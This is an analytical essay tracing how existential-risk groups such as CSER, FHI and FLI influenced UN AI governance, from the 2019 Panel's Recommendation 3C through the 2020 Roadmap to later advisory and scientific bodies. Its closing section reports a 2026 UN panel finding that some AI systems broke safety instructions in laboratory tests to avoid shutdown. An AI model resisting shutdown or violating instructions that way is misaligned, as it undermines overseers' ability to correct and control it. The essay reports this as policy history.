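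The most unusual part of the advice was a proposed UN AI Research Organisation. Governments would fund it to build AI for public purposes such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and the environment. As a secondary task, it could do basic AI research in the safest setting possible. The hope was that it would draw talented people towards cooperative work. The advice did not discuss whether a well-funded public laboratory might instead become another competitor in the AI race.

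Kemp and colleagues also wanted an AI body to give votes to "critical stakeholder group representatives" as well as states. They took the idea from the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote alongside governments in each national delegation. Having a vote would have been a large change for organisations such as CSER, which could otherwise only advise.

Neither the Panel nor the Secretary-General could create a specialised agency, which needs a treaty among states, or a subsidiary body, which needs a decision by the General Assembly.

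### Recommendation 3C

The Panel made eleven recommendations in five groups, and one of them, 3C, is about AI. The Panel placed it under human rights and human agency. In substance, it says four things:

1. People should design "autonomous intelligent systems" so that others can explain the systems' decisions, and humans should be accountable for how the systems are used.
2. Audits and certification schemes should check that AI systems meet engineering and ethical standards. Governments and other stakeholders should both have a part in developing those standards.
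3. "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines."
4. Many stakeholders should cooperate to think through how standards and principles, such as transparency and non-bias, should work in different social settings.

The Panel did not say who should carry out most of this. Recommendation 3A urged the Secretary-General to order a review of human rights law, and 3B called on social media companies to work with governments, while 3C did not assign audits to any agency or set a date. The table below compares the paper's requests and warnings with the Panel's recommendations, including the few outside 3C that are similar.

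| Kemp and colleagues | The Panel's recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency as a near-term problem | 3C: explainable decisions; transparency as a principle | Matched |
| Bias and justice as a near-term problem | 3C: non-bias as a principle | Matched |
| Human oversight of AI in weapons, decision support and infrastructure | 3C: accountable humans; no life and death decisions by machines | Partly matched; stricter on life and death |
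| Working rules for existing principles, with attention to conflicts between them | 3C: cooperation on applying standards and principles | Partly matched; nothing on conflicts |
| Votes for stakeholder groups beside states | 3C: standards through "multi-stakeholder and multilateral approaches" | Partly matched; no votes |
| Review of AI principles every three years | 5B: an "adaptive, agile" approach to digital regulation | Partly matched; no interval |
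| A UN organisation to build AI for public purposes | 1B: a platform to share digital public goods and pool data | Partly matched; no laboratory |
| A dedicated UN regime for AI | 5A: consultation on mechanisms for digital cooperation in general | Absent |
| A coordinator of international AI law | 5A: a possible UN technology envoy | Absent |
| An intergovernmental panel to measure and forecast AI | None | Absent |
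| High-level machine intelligence and catastrophic damage | None | Absent |
| None | 3C: audits and certification schemes | The Panel's only |

### Weighing the matches

The Panel's report matches the advice on the most common requests. Kemp and colleagues themselves reported that most existing sets of principles agreed on values such as fairness. The OECD had just adopted its principles, so the Panel would very probably have written in favour of explainable and unbiased systems even if CSER and FHI had sent nothing.

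The partial matches outside 3C are no stronger. The Cambridge submission cited the Secretary-General's 2018 strategy on new technologies for the idea that AI should serve the development goals. The Panel reported to him, so it had little need of the submission to link digital technology with those goals.

The recommendations include none of the paper's requests that few others made, above all the UN research organisation and the votes for stakeholders. This is slight evidence against the paper having influenced the Panel. Suppose an observer starts with a 10 per cent belief that the Panel worked from the paper, and thinks the Panel would then have had a 30 per cent chance of adopting at least one of these requests, and almost no chance otherwise. Finding none adopted lowers the belief to (0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90), or about 7 per cent. The change is small because panels often ignore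 bold ideas, even from people whose advice they value.

The paper does not mention auditing and certification, the most practical part of Recommendation 3C, so the idea must have come from another source or from the Panel itself.

The Panel sometimes credited its sources. Its report quotes the submission by Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation in Santiago de Chile, by name. Recommendation 3C carries no such credit, so its textual matches with the paper discussed here do not by themselves show that the Panel used the paper.

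Responses to the Panel's report suggest why the institutional proposals would have struggled in any case. *Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation* (Carvell, 2019) reports those gathered by EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. Respondents generally wanted to improve existing frameworks and were averse to creating new ones. They strongly supported the Panel's attention to AI, but several thought that detailed proposals on auditing and certification should not pre-empt work under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU and the G20. These respondents would presumably have found a new UN agency for AI far more premature than certification.

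### "Life and death decisions"

The Panel's sentence on life and death closely resembles one already published by FLI, an existential-risk group. Signatories to FLI's July 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". Eleven months later the Panel expressed the same idea with the same verb and construction.

The likeness is closer than any in the CSER and FHI paper, which called only for "effective human oversight" of military AI. But the sentence could have reached the Panel by other routes. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had talked for years about delegating decisions to kill. In August 2018 the UN talks that Gill chaired produced a list of possible guiding principles, one of which was that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred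 to machines". Gill then helped run the Panel's secretariat. Guterres, who had appointed the Panel, said in Lisbon in November 2018 that machines able to take human lives at their own discretion were morally repugnant and that international law should ban them.

The Panel's wording is also broader than any of these. Read literally, "life and death decisions" covers a hospital program that chooses which patient gets the last ventilator, and perhaps the braking software in a car. The Panel put the sentence in its human rights chapter, separate from its recommendation on trust and security, while FLI's pledge and the UN talks were about weapons. Crediting FLI with the wording requires explaining both the shared verb and the wider scope, and a drafter who had followed the weapons debate in general could have produced both.

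This sentence is a strong textual match with FLI's pledge and weak evidence that FLI caused it.

### What the submission was for

Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, expected a submission to have little effect on a final text. In comments under *CSER and FHI advice to UN High-level Panel*, a copy of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called open calls for evidence "noisy processes" and a poor way to influence policy on controversial subjects. The submissions he worked on mostly summarised published work and made sensible, uncontroversial recommendations.

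He wrote that they also occasionally tried to keep open the "Overton window", the range of ideas people regard as fit for serious discussion. In a submission, they might say that many experts think human-level AI is possible at some uncertain date and that safety research is already useful, but they would not say that extinction is imminent. He remembered other submissions that dismissed or ridiculed existential risk from AI, and he wanted officials to hear the opposite view from a respectable source. The single sentence on high-level machine intelligence fits that purpose.

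He expected the paper's main benefit to come later, through invitations. He thought an official already interested in the subject could more easily justify a long meeting with a centre whose advice had been well received than with a "random centre somewhere working on slightly unusual topics".

This is plausible but hard to test. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that he could not separate the effect of submissions from that of the Oxford and Cambridge names, the centres' academic record and meetings that would have taken place anyway. He cited favourable feedback on this and earlier submissions as a sign that officials had received them well, but noted that the latest were too recent to have shown much effect. Feedback relayed by the group itself does not establish influence. The forum member who had asked him for evidence added that outsiders could hardly tell whether such advice was common sense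 or a controversial view that someone ought to be contesting.

### A missing submission, two endnotes and a donor

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems not to have answered the Panel's call. Its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a letter to Gill, by then the UN's technology envoy, introduces FLI by its Asilomar principles, its network of researchers and its role as civil society champion for AI in the follow-up to the Panel, but does not mention advice to the Panel itself. The letter is not a full history of FLI's work, but an earlier submission would have been an obvious thing to mention to Gill, whose office would have received it.

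FLI's ideas still reached the Panel through other people's documents. Kemp and colleagues referred the Panel to FLI's list of 14 policy challenges from AI. The Panel's report cites the Asilomar principles in endnote 10. Under principle 8, an autonomous system that takes part in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Recommendation 3C also includes explanation, audit and human authority, but applies them to AI systems in general.

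The endnote is better evidence than similarity alone because it shows that the Panel or its staff knew of the document. It does not show which ideas they took from it, and the principles cover many subjects. Principle 2 alone, as reprinted in the California resolution available from LegiScan, raises hacking, the effect of automation on jobs, and the reform of legal systems. In its recommendations, the Panel adopted nothing from the five principles on longer-term issues, which are the ones that distinguish an existential-risk group. The principles and the Panel both favour explanation and audit, but the Panel could have taken this from the many engineers and lawyers who were asking for the same things.

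Endnote 4 of the Panel's report cites AI Impacts, the Berkeley forecasting group, so someone on the Panel's side had come across its work. None of the Panel's recommendations can be traced to that work, and none calls for forecasts of AI progress, although the CSER and FHI paper also requested them.

The Global Challenges Foundation, which counts as an existential-risk group only under the wider definition of risk, is listed among the Panel's donors. The Panel's chapter on global governance, the foundation's own cause, sets out three models for organising digital cooperation. But Guterres had set the subject in the Panel's terms of reference, so the Panel would have written the chapter whoever paid. The donation shows that the foundation took part and helped make the work possible, but not that it influenced any of the report's text.

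## The Future of Life Institute as a champion of the AI recommendation

After the Panel finished its work in June 2019, the UN chose governments, UN offices or outside organisations as "champions" of each recommendation, to lead discussion of what to do next. FLI became a champion of Recommendation 3C, on AI, alongside the governments of Finland and France. CSER and FHI had sent written advice but had not gained such a role.

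### From implementing to advising

UN officials at first gave the champions an ambitious role. CADE's *UN to launch small groups of 'champions'* reports that the Group of Friends on Digital Technologies, a circle of governments led by Mexico, Singapore and Finland, was told at its first meeting in New York that small groups of champions would implement the Panel's recommendations and guide others in doing so. In autumn 2019 the UN's follow-up team still expected practical implementation. Its summary of the feedback so far, the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, describes plans for "multistakeholder action roundtables" beginning in December, each with three champions, one of them from the UN, and 10 to 20 "key constituents" from different parts of the world.

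The UN later described a smaller role on a web page also titled *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, where it gave eight round tables the task of discussing "if and how the recommendations can be advanced". ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, joined the 3C round table as a key constituent and likewise expected to advise on the status and feasibility of the recommendations, so that the Secretary-General could prepare his Roadmap. In practice a champion coordinated a group of experts and led its discussions, whereas the original role would have required getting audits and certification schemes under way.

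The role is easy to confuse with others in the same process.

| Role | Who held it | What it allowed | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel member | Twenty people whom Guterres appointed, serving in a personal capacity | Writing the June 2019 report, including 3C | Edson Prestes |
| Champion | Governments, UN offices and organisations | Coordinating and leading a round table on one recommendation | FLI |
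| Key constituent | Organisations with relevant expertise | Contributing to a round table that others led | ICT4Peace |
| Drafter of the Roadmap | The Secretary-General's staff | Choosing which advice to use and in what words | The staff as a whole |

FLI became a champion after the Panel had published Recommendation 3C, so the role gave it no say in the text. FLI could still affect what the UN did about the recommendation.

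### About 100 replies and two dozen places

Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN under-secretary-general and special adviser to Guterres, ran the follow-up. His office sent the Panel's report to some 400 parties, including every member state, and received almost 100 responses, according to the UN's official list of participants as of 24 April 2020, *Follow-up to the Report of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2020). Many respondents also volunteered to lead or join a discussion.

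Other UN counts differ slightly. The follow-up team had more than 80 written replies by autumn 2019, and the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* gives higher totals than the April list for both parties approached and replies. By any of these counts, between a fifth and a quarter of those approached replied.

The eight round tables needed 10 to 20 key constituents each, or 80 to 160 in total, and only about 100 parties had replied, so a volunteer had a good chance of some kind of place. Some parties filled several places. ICT4Peace, for example, also joined the round tables on human rights and on digital trust and security. An organisation's name on a list of key constituents shows little more than that it was interested and replied to an email.

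Becoming a champion was harder because there were only 24 places, three for each round table, and the UN kept eight for its own offices. That left 16 for everyone else, or roughly one for every six parties that had replied. The UN chose these champions from the volunteers based on their experience, their engagement with the Panel in 2019, and a balance of regions and types of organisation.

The UN stated these criteria for the champions as a whole, so its reasons for picking FLI can only be inferred. FLI had experience, having organised the Asilomar principles and a pledge against autonomous weapons. Its engagement with the Panel is less clear. The Panel cited the Asilomar principles, but FLI seems not to have answered the Panel's call for contributions. FLI did not improve the regional balance, since the other outside champions of 3C were two wealthy European countries. Its strongest qualification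 was probably that it was the only champion of 3C that was neither a government nor a UN body.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the arrangement a little differently, writing on its page *Global AI governance at the UN* that it was "invited to co-champion" the subject. Both accounts could be true if FLI volunteered and was then invited, but "invited" alone suggests that the UN had sought it out.

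### The other champions

FLI championed 3C alongside Finland, France, UNESCO, Hochschild's office and UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's initiative for using big data and AI in development and humanitarian work. UNESCO is not on the list for the round table's first session but is on the April 2020 list of champions. Even without UNESCO, there were more champions than the three the UN had planned.

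Most of the participants had AI projects of their own. France was building the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) with Canada, outside the UN. UNESCO had begun work on a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in 2021. Finland helped lead the Group of Friends, and Hochschild's office had to produce the follow-up. FLI had a small budget and was by far the smallest participant.

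Some of the key constituents, including OpenAI, the OECD, The Future Society and the free-expression group Article 19, also had far greater resources or a more secure place in AI policy than FLI. The Future Society's Brussels representative had long-term worries about AI much like FLI's. An outsider who wanted to bring up extinction at this round table would therefore have had several sympathetic listeners, along with officials whose governments or agencies were busy with other aims.

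### What the round table had to work with

The follow-up team set three goals for the first meetings. Champions and key constituents were to agree on a realistic outcome by the 75th session of the UN General Assembly, which would open in September 2020, and on milestones and indicators for the year. They were also to identify people missing from the conversation.

*HLP Followup Roundtable 3C Artificial Intelligence*, the UN's summary of the 3C round table, records an opening remark that the recommendation was "uncontroversial and indisputable, but also very general". This fairly described the champions' difficulty. Nobody objected to explainable and accountable AI, but the Panel had not said who should write the standards, pay for the audits or decide when a system had failed one. The round table could be useful only by being more specific, and every specific proposal risked losing some of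 the agreement.

The United Nations team reported that larger countries were resisting the recommendations alongside 3C on cybersecurity and the structure of digital cooperation. Many smaller states wanted the more controversial recommendations carried out but were reluctant to confront major powers. The team saw this as possible "multilateralism fatigue". A champion who proposed a new international regulator for AI would have met the same resistance.

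The written replies on 3C, which the team summarised without naming their authors, were mostly about problems that already existed:

- **Whose priorities count.** Respondents complained that the people who influenced regulation were based in rich countries with plentiful data, although poorer countries had the most to gain and lose from AI. They wanted policymakers from developing countries to take part and help to write AI policy that suited local conditions.
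- **Exported risk.** Some companies tested unfinished products on vulnerable people or in poorer countries, practices that respondents called "predatory beta-testing" and "ethics dumping".
- **Intellectual property.** One suggestion was to begin exploratory talks on how patent and copyright policy should treat AI.
- **Weapons.** Respondents wanted some human involvement in the use of force, and principles to define it. They also wanted protocols or technical measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a conflict by accident.

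Accidental escalation is the item in the summary closest to the worries of an existential-risk group, since it could involve two nuclear-armed states. FLI may have submitted it, but arms-control organisations with no interest in extinction had the same fear. The summary does not mention human-level AI or extinction, but it is explicitly incomplete, so someone may have raised them.

One passage in the summary almost certainly originated with Microsoft, even if someone else sent it to the UN. It lists fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency and accountability as the principles needed to guide AI. Microsoft had published the same six principles in the same order in 2018, and the UN team introduced them with a sentence nearly identical to Microsoft's. Many organisations could have asked for fairness or transparency, but hardly anyone would have arrived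 independently at the same grouping, order and introduction. Nothing in the summary points as clearly to FLI.

### An advisory body with three aims

FLI says that it and the other champions recommended a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation. The body would have three aims:

1. build global capacity to develop and use AI;
2. address the lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions;
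3. use AI to support the Sustainable Development Goals.

The first two aims address the written replies, in which respondents had asked for help with AI policy in developing countries and objected to the dominance of rich countries. The third was already the UN's general purpose for digital technology. The champions seem to have fulfilled their role of turning what others had said into a proposal that most of them could accept.

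None of the aims concerns safety or extinction, and none repeats any of FLI's five longer-term Asilomar principles. The proposal was also more modest than the advice CSER and FHI had sent the Panel. They had proposed an intergovernmental panel that would measure and forecast AI progress, but the champions' body was not given either task.

FLI could still have had its own reason to support the proposal. Its adviser Jared Brown argued for getting involved early in a new policy field, and a standing advisory body might take up severe risks later, once its members knew and trusted one another. This would explain why an organisation founded to prevent catastrophe put its name to a proposal about development and representation. FLI may also have agreed with the three aims, or been outnumbered.

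In the Roadmap, the Secretary-General said he intended to establish an advisory body on AI. This proposal is therefore the best candidate for a result of FLI's time as a champion, but it is hard to give FLI much of the credit. The champions made the recommendation together, and FLI does not claim to have thought of it first. One champion, Hochschild's office, also coordinated the process that produced the Roadmap. The idea may have started in that office and then gained the support of two governments and a non-profit, or it may equally have come from FLI, and the Roadmap's text does not show which.

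Even if FLI did not first suggest the recommendation, its support could have been useful to the UN, though this would be a smaller contribution than supplying the idea. A proposal for a body in which civil society would sit beside governments looks better if a civil society organisation has helped to make it.

FLI's accounts of the role name the institute but no individual. Jessica Cussins Newman was its AI policy specialist in mid-2020, according to *FLI June, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020). She or Brown would have been the natural person to send, but their job titles don't prove that either attended. Both also worked with other organisations, so either could have represented more than FLI's interests.

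### The consultation on AI and peace

FLI continued to use its role as champion after the Roadmap appeared. In September 2020 it held a consultation called "Artificial Intelligence and the Promotion of Peace", described in its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022*, a one-paragraph account among the UN's disarmament documents. The consultation's title resembles the Roadmap's wording, in which the Secretary-General called for AI that "promotes peace", among other things. Here FLI probably took the phrase from the UN, because the Roadmap came out three months earlier. The September date also fits the follow-up team's wish for a result by the General Assembly's new session.

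According to FLI, the consultation found that linking work on AI more closely with disarmament would require including more people in the discussions, involving companies more, and getting governments to go beyond guiding principles.

The call for more inclusion repeated a point from 2019, when respondents had written that developing countries were clearly underrepresented in the debate on autonomous weapons. The call for companies to do more also applied to the champions of 3C, none of which was a company. Opinion on guiding principles may have shifted. In 2019 some respondents had asked the UN to define principles for human involvement in the use of force. Later that year the governments in the UN's weapons talks adopted eleven guiding principles, and by September 2020 FLI's participants wanted more than these.

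That conclusion suited FLI, which had been asking for international laws against autonomous weapons since its 2018 pledge. FLI invited the participants, ran the meeting and wrote the summary, so the findings show what it wanted the UN's disarmament officials to take from the discussion, but they are weak evidence of what governments or companies in general thought. They also show FLI raising its own concerns through the subject of weapons. This was one area in which an existential-risk group could speak openly about grave danger, because diplomats had been discussing the dangers of autonomous weapons for years.

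### When FLI became a champion

The United Nations list of 24 April 2020 names FLI as a champion of 3C, so FLI was wrong when it wrote in 2026 that the UN had named it a champion in 2021. FLI held its September 2020 consultation as a champion. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, described the role as part of the year's work in the *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021), which may be where the later date came from.

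The appointment was probably even earlier. According to its summary from autumn 2019, the follow-up team had already chosen the champions for each recommendation, and they would hold their first meetings in December. However, the team had planned three champions for each round table, and the 3C group grew beyond that, so FLI could have joined during the winter. It therefore became a champion sometime between autumn 2019 and 24 April 2020.

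FLI joined the round table before the Secretary-General issued the Roadmap. If the UN had appointed it in 2021, FLI could only have helped carry out decisions he had already made. By getting the date wrong, FLI makes its role look less important than it was.

### How FLI has used the title

At first FLI gave its title of champion little publicity. Its newsletter for June 2020, the month the Roadmap was launched, devoted the policy section to an open letter with more than 120 signatories on the European Commission's plans for AI regulation. The Roadmap appeared only as a link to a UNESCO item at the end of a list of news coverage.

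In January 2021, Tegmark began his account of the past year's AI policy work with FLI's title of champion, adding that the "final recommendations" had included the sentence "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines". The Panel had published that sentence before there were any champions, so FLI cannot have helped to put it there as a champion through the round table, though a supporter reading Tegmark's account would probably conclude that it had.

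FLI also spoke differently to its supporters than it did at the UN. Tegmark opened his letter by asking whether people would use their growing technological power to end disease and poverty or to drive more species extinct, "including our own". The three aims that FLI endorsed at the UN contain no such language.

Over time FLI also changed what it said it had championed. The UN had chosen champions to lead discussion of the Panel's recommendations. In its disarmament summary FLI calls itself co-champion of 3C "in the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation", and its UN page refers to the AI initiative within the Roadmap. But 3C was the Panel's recommendation, and the Roadmap was the Secretary-General's response to it. FLI's wording suggests that it was commissioned to carry out the Secretary-General's plan. There is some basis for this, since FLI held its consultation after the Roadmap came out,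 but the UN describes the role only in terms of preparing the Roadmap.

The title may have helped FLI obtain later invitations, as Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped CSER's written advice would. In 2021 FLI took part in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons and addressed an intergovernmental conference on human control at the invitation of Austria's foreign minister. FLI mentions its role as champion first in the same summary. But Austria would have had good reason to invite FLI anyway, because FLI had been campaigning on these weapons for years and Austria was one of the governments most strongly in favour of a ban.

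FLI's later work most clearly resembles its work as a champion in its method. A champion's job was to gather people from different sectors and pass their views to a UN office. FLI did this again when the UN began work on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that governments adopted in 2024. It held an online consultation with 41 people from 25 non-profits, universities, companies and international organisations, then sent the results to the UN's technology envoy. FLI's *GDC submission 25 Stakeholders in the field of Artificial Intelligence* covered transparency, accountability, fairness and shared prosperity, and listed commitments for the UN, regulators, independent third parties, AI developers and others. FLI also sent feedback in its own name. The first of the four subjects in that feedback was identifying and mitigating risk, which the champions had left out of their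 three aims.

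## What the Secretary-General's Roadmap adopted

The champions could only recommend, and Guterres decided what went into the Roadmap. Seven of its 96 numbered paragraphs are about AI. He described the problems in paragraphs 53 to 57 and his plans in paragraphs 88 and 89.

### Three gaps and an intention

Guterres began with AI's existing uses in navigation, content recommendation and genome research, and with forecasts that it would add nearly $4 trillion to global markets by 2022. He then wrote that it could also "significantly compromise the safety and agency of users worldwide", giving as examples weapons that make life and death decisions and deepfakes that sway public opinion.

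The Secretary-General said that the Panel's recommendation on AI had drawn "hundreds of responses". That is hard to reconcile with the start of the Roadmap, where he counted "more than 100" replies to the Panel's whole report. He may have reached the higher figure by counting separate comments.

The Secretary-General saw three remaining problems. Developing countries were largely missing from the main forums on AI, although they had a great deal to gain. The many existing initiatives had no common platform, and countries outside them could not easily use their work. Governments also needed more expertise to oversee AI and to apply it to the Sustainable Development Goals. All three problems concern who governs AI and how well prepared they are, not dangers arising from the technology itself. Kurbalija, who had helped run the Panel's secretariat, observed in *Digital Roadmap* that such gaps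 could apply to any other digital subject.

Guterres proposed a "multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation", with members from governments, UN offices, companies, universities and civil society. It would advise him and governments on AI that was safe, trustworthy and sustainable, respected human rights and promoted peace. Members could also use it to share good practice and discuss technical standards, as long as the body took account of "existing mandates and institutions". Kurbalija read that condition as caution about giving AI its own governance system.

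Kurbalija also ranked the Roadmap's promises by the strength of their verbs. Guterres wrote that he "will establish" a coalition on digital inclusion, but only that he "intend[s] to establish" the AI body. Kurbalija put the AI body fourth among the five actions Guterres had reserved for himself.

After months of round tables, Guterres dropped much of Recommendation 3C, which FLI had championed. His paragraphs on AI left out the Panel's calls for explainable decisions, audits and certification, and kept only an exchange of views on "standardization and compliance efforts".

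### A ban without a next step

Guterres kept one sentence of 3C whole, the Panel's view that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." He narrowed this broad statement to weapons by writing that it matched his own call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The ban on autonomous weapons appears only in the Roadmap's review of the Panel's recommendations. Guterres left it out of the action points, noting that states were already discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. He therefore supported FLI's most public cause but proposed no new measure to advance it. In July 2026, Johnson described such weapons in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* as already the norm on the battlefield.

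### No mention of advanced AI

In the Roadmap, Guterres did not discuss AI that matches or exceeds human ability, people losing control of AI systems, or extinction. The words "existential" and "catastrophic" do not appear in it. His only forecast for AI was economic, although CSER and FHI had asked the UN to forecast AI's capabilities.

In the Roadmap's closing paragraph, Guterres wrote that "future generations will judge" whether the present generation had seized the opportunities of digital technology. UN leaders often refer to future generations, so the phrase is not evidence of long-termism or of contact with an existential-risk group.

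The omission is not surprising, because neither the champions' three aims nor the UN's summary of the written replies had mentioned advanced AI or extinction. Officials also had little public evidence of rapid progress in general-purpose AI. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, the language model that first made many people outside the field take notice, on 28 May 2020, and the Roadmap is dated the next day.

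### Whose advisory body?

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Our work*, a list of the institute's proudest achievements, says that FLI's recommendations on AI governance "were adopted" in the Roadmap. The advisory body is the only plausible candidate, and at first sight the evidence is strong. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page summary of the Roadmap, gives the body the same three aims as FLI's account of what the champions proposed, in the same order and with only a comma's difference.

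The match is too close for coincidence, but FLI probably copied the UN. FLI cited this UN summary in a footnote when it wrote to the UN about the advisory body in March 2023. FLI's page with the three aims refers to a 2024 UN summit as still to come, so it was written or revised long after the Roadmap appeared. The page looks like a later description in the UN's words, so it is poor evidence of what the champions proposed in early 2020. The champions may still have written the aims first. Guterres's complaint about a "lack of representation and inclusiveness in global discussions" uses one of the phrases, so at least that wording existed by May 2020.

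Proposals for international AI bodies made before the champions met included Canada and France's International Panel on AI and Kemp and colleagues' UN regime. Both were more ambitious than an advisory body, but they show that a new forum for AI was an obvious suggestion by 2020.

Guterres usually proposed multi-stakeholder bodies for digital problems. In the Roadmap he also promised a multi-stakeholder coalition on digital inclusion and a multi-stakeholder network on capacity-building, and he supported a multi-stakeholder high-level body for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy. FLI championed none of those subjects, so he would probably have proposed a similar body for AI without its help.

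One official record supports the champions' case. Guterres wrote that he had "carefully considered" the round tables' advice in preparing both parts of the Roadmap that deal with AI. This makes it likely that the 3C group as a whole affected the text and influenced the advisory body, but FLI's separate contribution remains unproven.

"Adopted" is also a generous word. Guterres had announced an intention, and no government had agreed to anything.

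### The sentence that was already there

The Future of Life Institute's other claim is easier to check because a record exists. In its January 2021 newsletter, Max Tegmark counted the sentence on life and death decisions among the champions' recommendations. But that sentence was already in the Panel's report, and Guterres credited the Panel, which suggests that it did not come from the round table.

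The champions of Recommendation 3C might have influenced which part of it Guterres emphasised. He wrote that the Panel's points on AI were important, "in particular" the one that life-and-death decisions should not be delegated to machines, and FLI had good reason to press for that emphasis. Guterres also had his own reason, as he had been calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018.

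FLI's 2018 weapons pledge would be a stronger basis for its claim. Fortune (2018) reported that over 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge, including Elon Musk and the co-founders of DeepMind, and that its sponsors published it at a large AI conference in Stockholm. A drafter for the Panel could easily have seen it, but that would be influence through a public campaign, unrelated to FLI's title of champion.

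### Forty months

The Secretary-General's technology office opened in early 2021, but the advisory body did not follow. The United Nations' *Update on Roadmap implementation April 2021* (2021) introduced the Roadmap by citing connectivity, inclusion, human rights and capacity-building as examples of its themes. Its *Update on Roadmap implementation July 2022* (2022) gave much the same examples, and neither list included AI.

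In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was still asking the UN to create the body, which undercuts its claim that the UN had adopted its recommendation. Its requests had also grown. FLI now wanted a forum where every country could discuss any AI question. It pointed out that 67 UN members were outside the weapons convention and that talks under that convention could not properly cover automated escalation, arms races or autonomy in nuclear and biological weapons. It also asked for a separate expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and suggested that the UN might later create an AI safety agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

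Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, forty months after he presented the Roadmap. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), traces its origin to the 2020 proposal. The timing suggests that the urgency came from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when governments that had ignored the idea for two years suddenly wanted advice. Guterres could then point to the plan in the Roadmap.

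This partly supports the argument of FLI's Jared Brown that early policy work produces results later. The commitment survived, but it was of no use until the politics changed.

The body had 39 members, whom its co-chairs described in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration* as coming from government, civil society, companies and universities. Ermert, in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform*, noted members from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and the Vatican. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, was also a member. Someone from the existential-risk groups had moved from advising the UN to helping draft a UN report, which none of them had done on the 2018 Panel. But all 39 served as individuals, and their report represents a "majority consensus", so nobody can attribute a particular sentence to Tallinn.

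### From advisory body to scientific panel

The Advisory Body also named three gaps in AI governance. Guterres had already named two of them, representation and coordination, in 2020. The third was now implementation, because countries had made many commitments but carried out too few. To show the lack of representation, it examined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD Principles and GPAI's 2022 ministerial declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

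Their first recommendation was an independent scientific panel, citing the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation as precedents. Their second was a regular policy dialogue among governments and other stakeholders. They offered only reflections on an international AI agency, which FLI and researchers from CSER and FHI had raised in different forms, and instead proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

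Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The Advisory Body's role is less clear than the order of publication suggests. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, traces both ideas from the Advisory Body's September report into the Compact. CEPA, a Washington think tank critical of the UN's plans, pointed out that the core proposals had appeared in the draft Compact while the Advisory Body was still debating its own draft. If CEPA is right, UN officials may have been the source of both texts. The influence of the UN's own experts is as difficult to prove as FLI's influence in 2020.

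The Compact did not settle how the panel would work. Morse, Trager and Lall reported in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (May 2025) that governments were still negotiating its form. The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue in a resolution of 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*, and Guterres proposed 40 of them to the Assembly for a three-year term. The co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had signed FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause.

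### When catastrophe entered UN texts

According to Johnson, Guterres warned the General Assembly in 2017 that AI could dramatically affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". His tone was graver than in the Roadmap three years later, but he fell well short of warning about extinction.

The change came in 2023. In July, Guterres told the Security Council that AI's own creators had warned of potentially catastrophic and existential risks. In November, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain, outside the UN, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both statements came after public warnings that spring, including FLI's letter and warnings from the heads of several AI companies. FLI's role as a champion in 2020 isn't needed to explain them.

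In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described the problem of control more soberly, writing that nobody yet understood AI's inner workings well enough to "fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". This concern is broader than losing control to a powerful machine, since it also applies to a chatbot that invents court cases.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was much more direct in July 2026. Its main warning, on the page for its *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the panel's finding that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel reported that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown. Bengio said that science could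 not rule out catastrophic harm from AI acting "on its own", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

The panel's members also expect self-improving AI to become part of the economy over time. In 2018, the Asilomar principle on self-improvement was the one that best distinguished existential-risk groups from everyone else. By 2026, the idea was no longer confined to those groups. The panel's members came from 37 countries, and Ressa said in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support. The members did not, however, adopt the principle's demand for strict controls.

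Discussion of severe AI risk reached the UN first in a speech and then in expert reports. States have been slower to include it in their own texts. In 2024 the General Assembly passed two resolutions on AI, and their titles refer to sustainable development and capacity-building, which were also concerns of the 2020 Roadmap.

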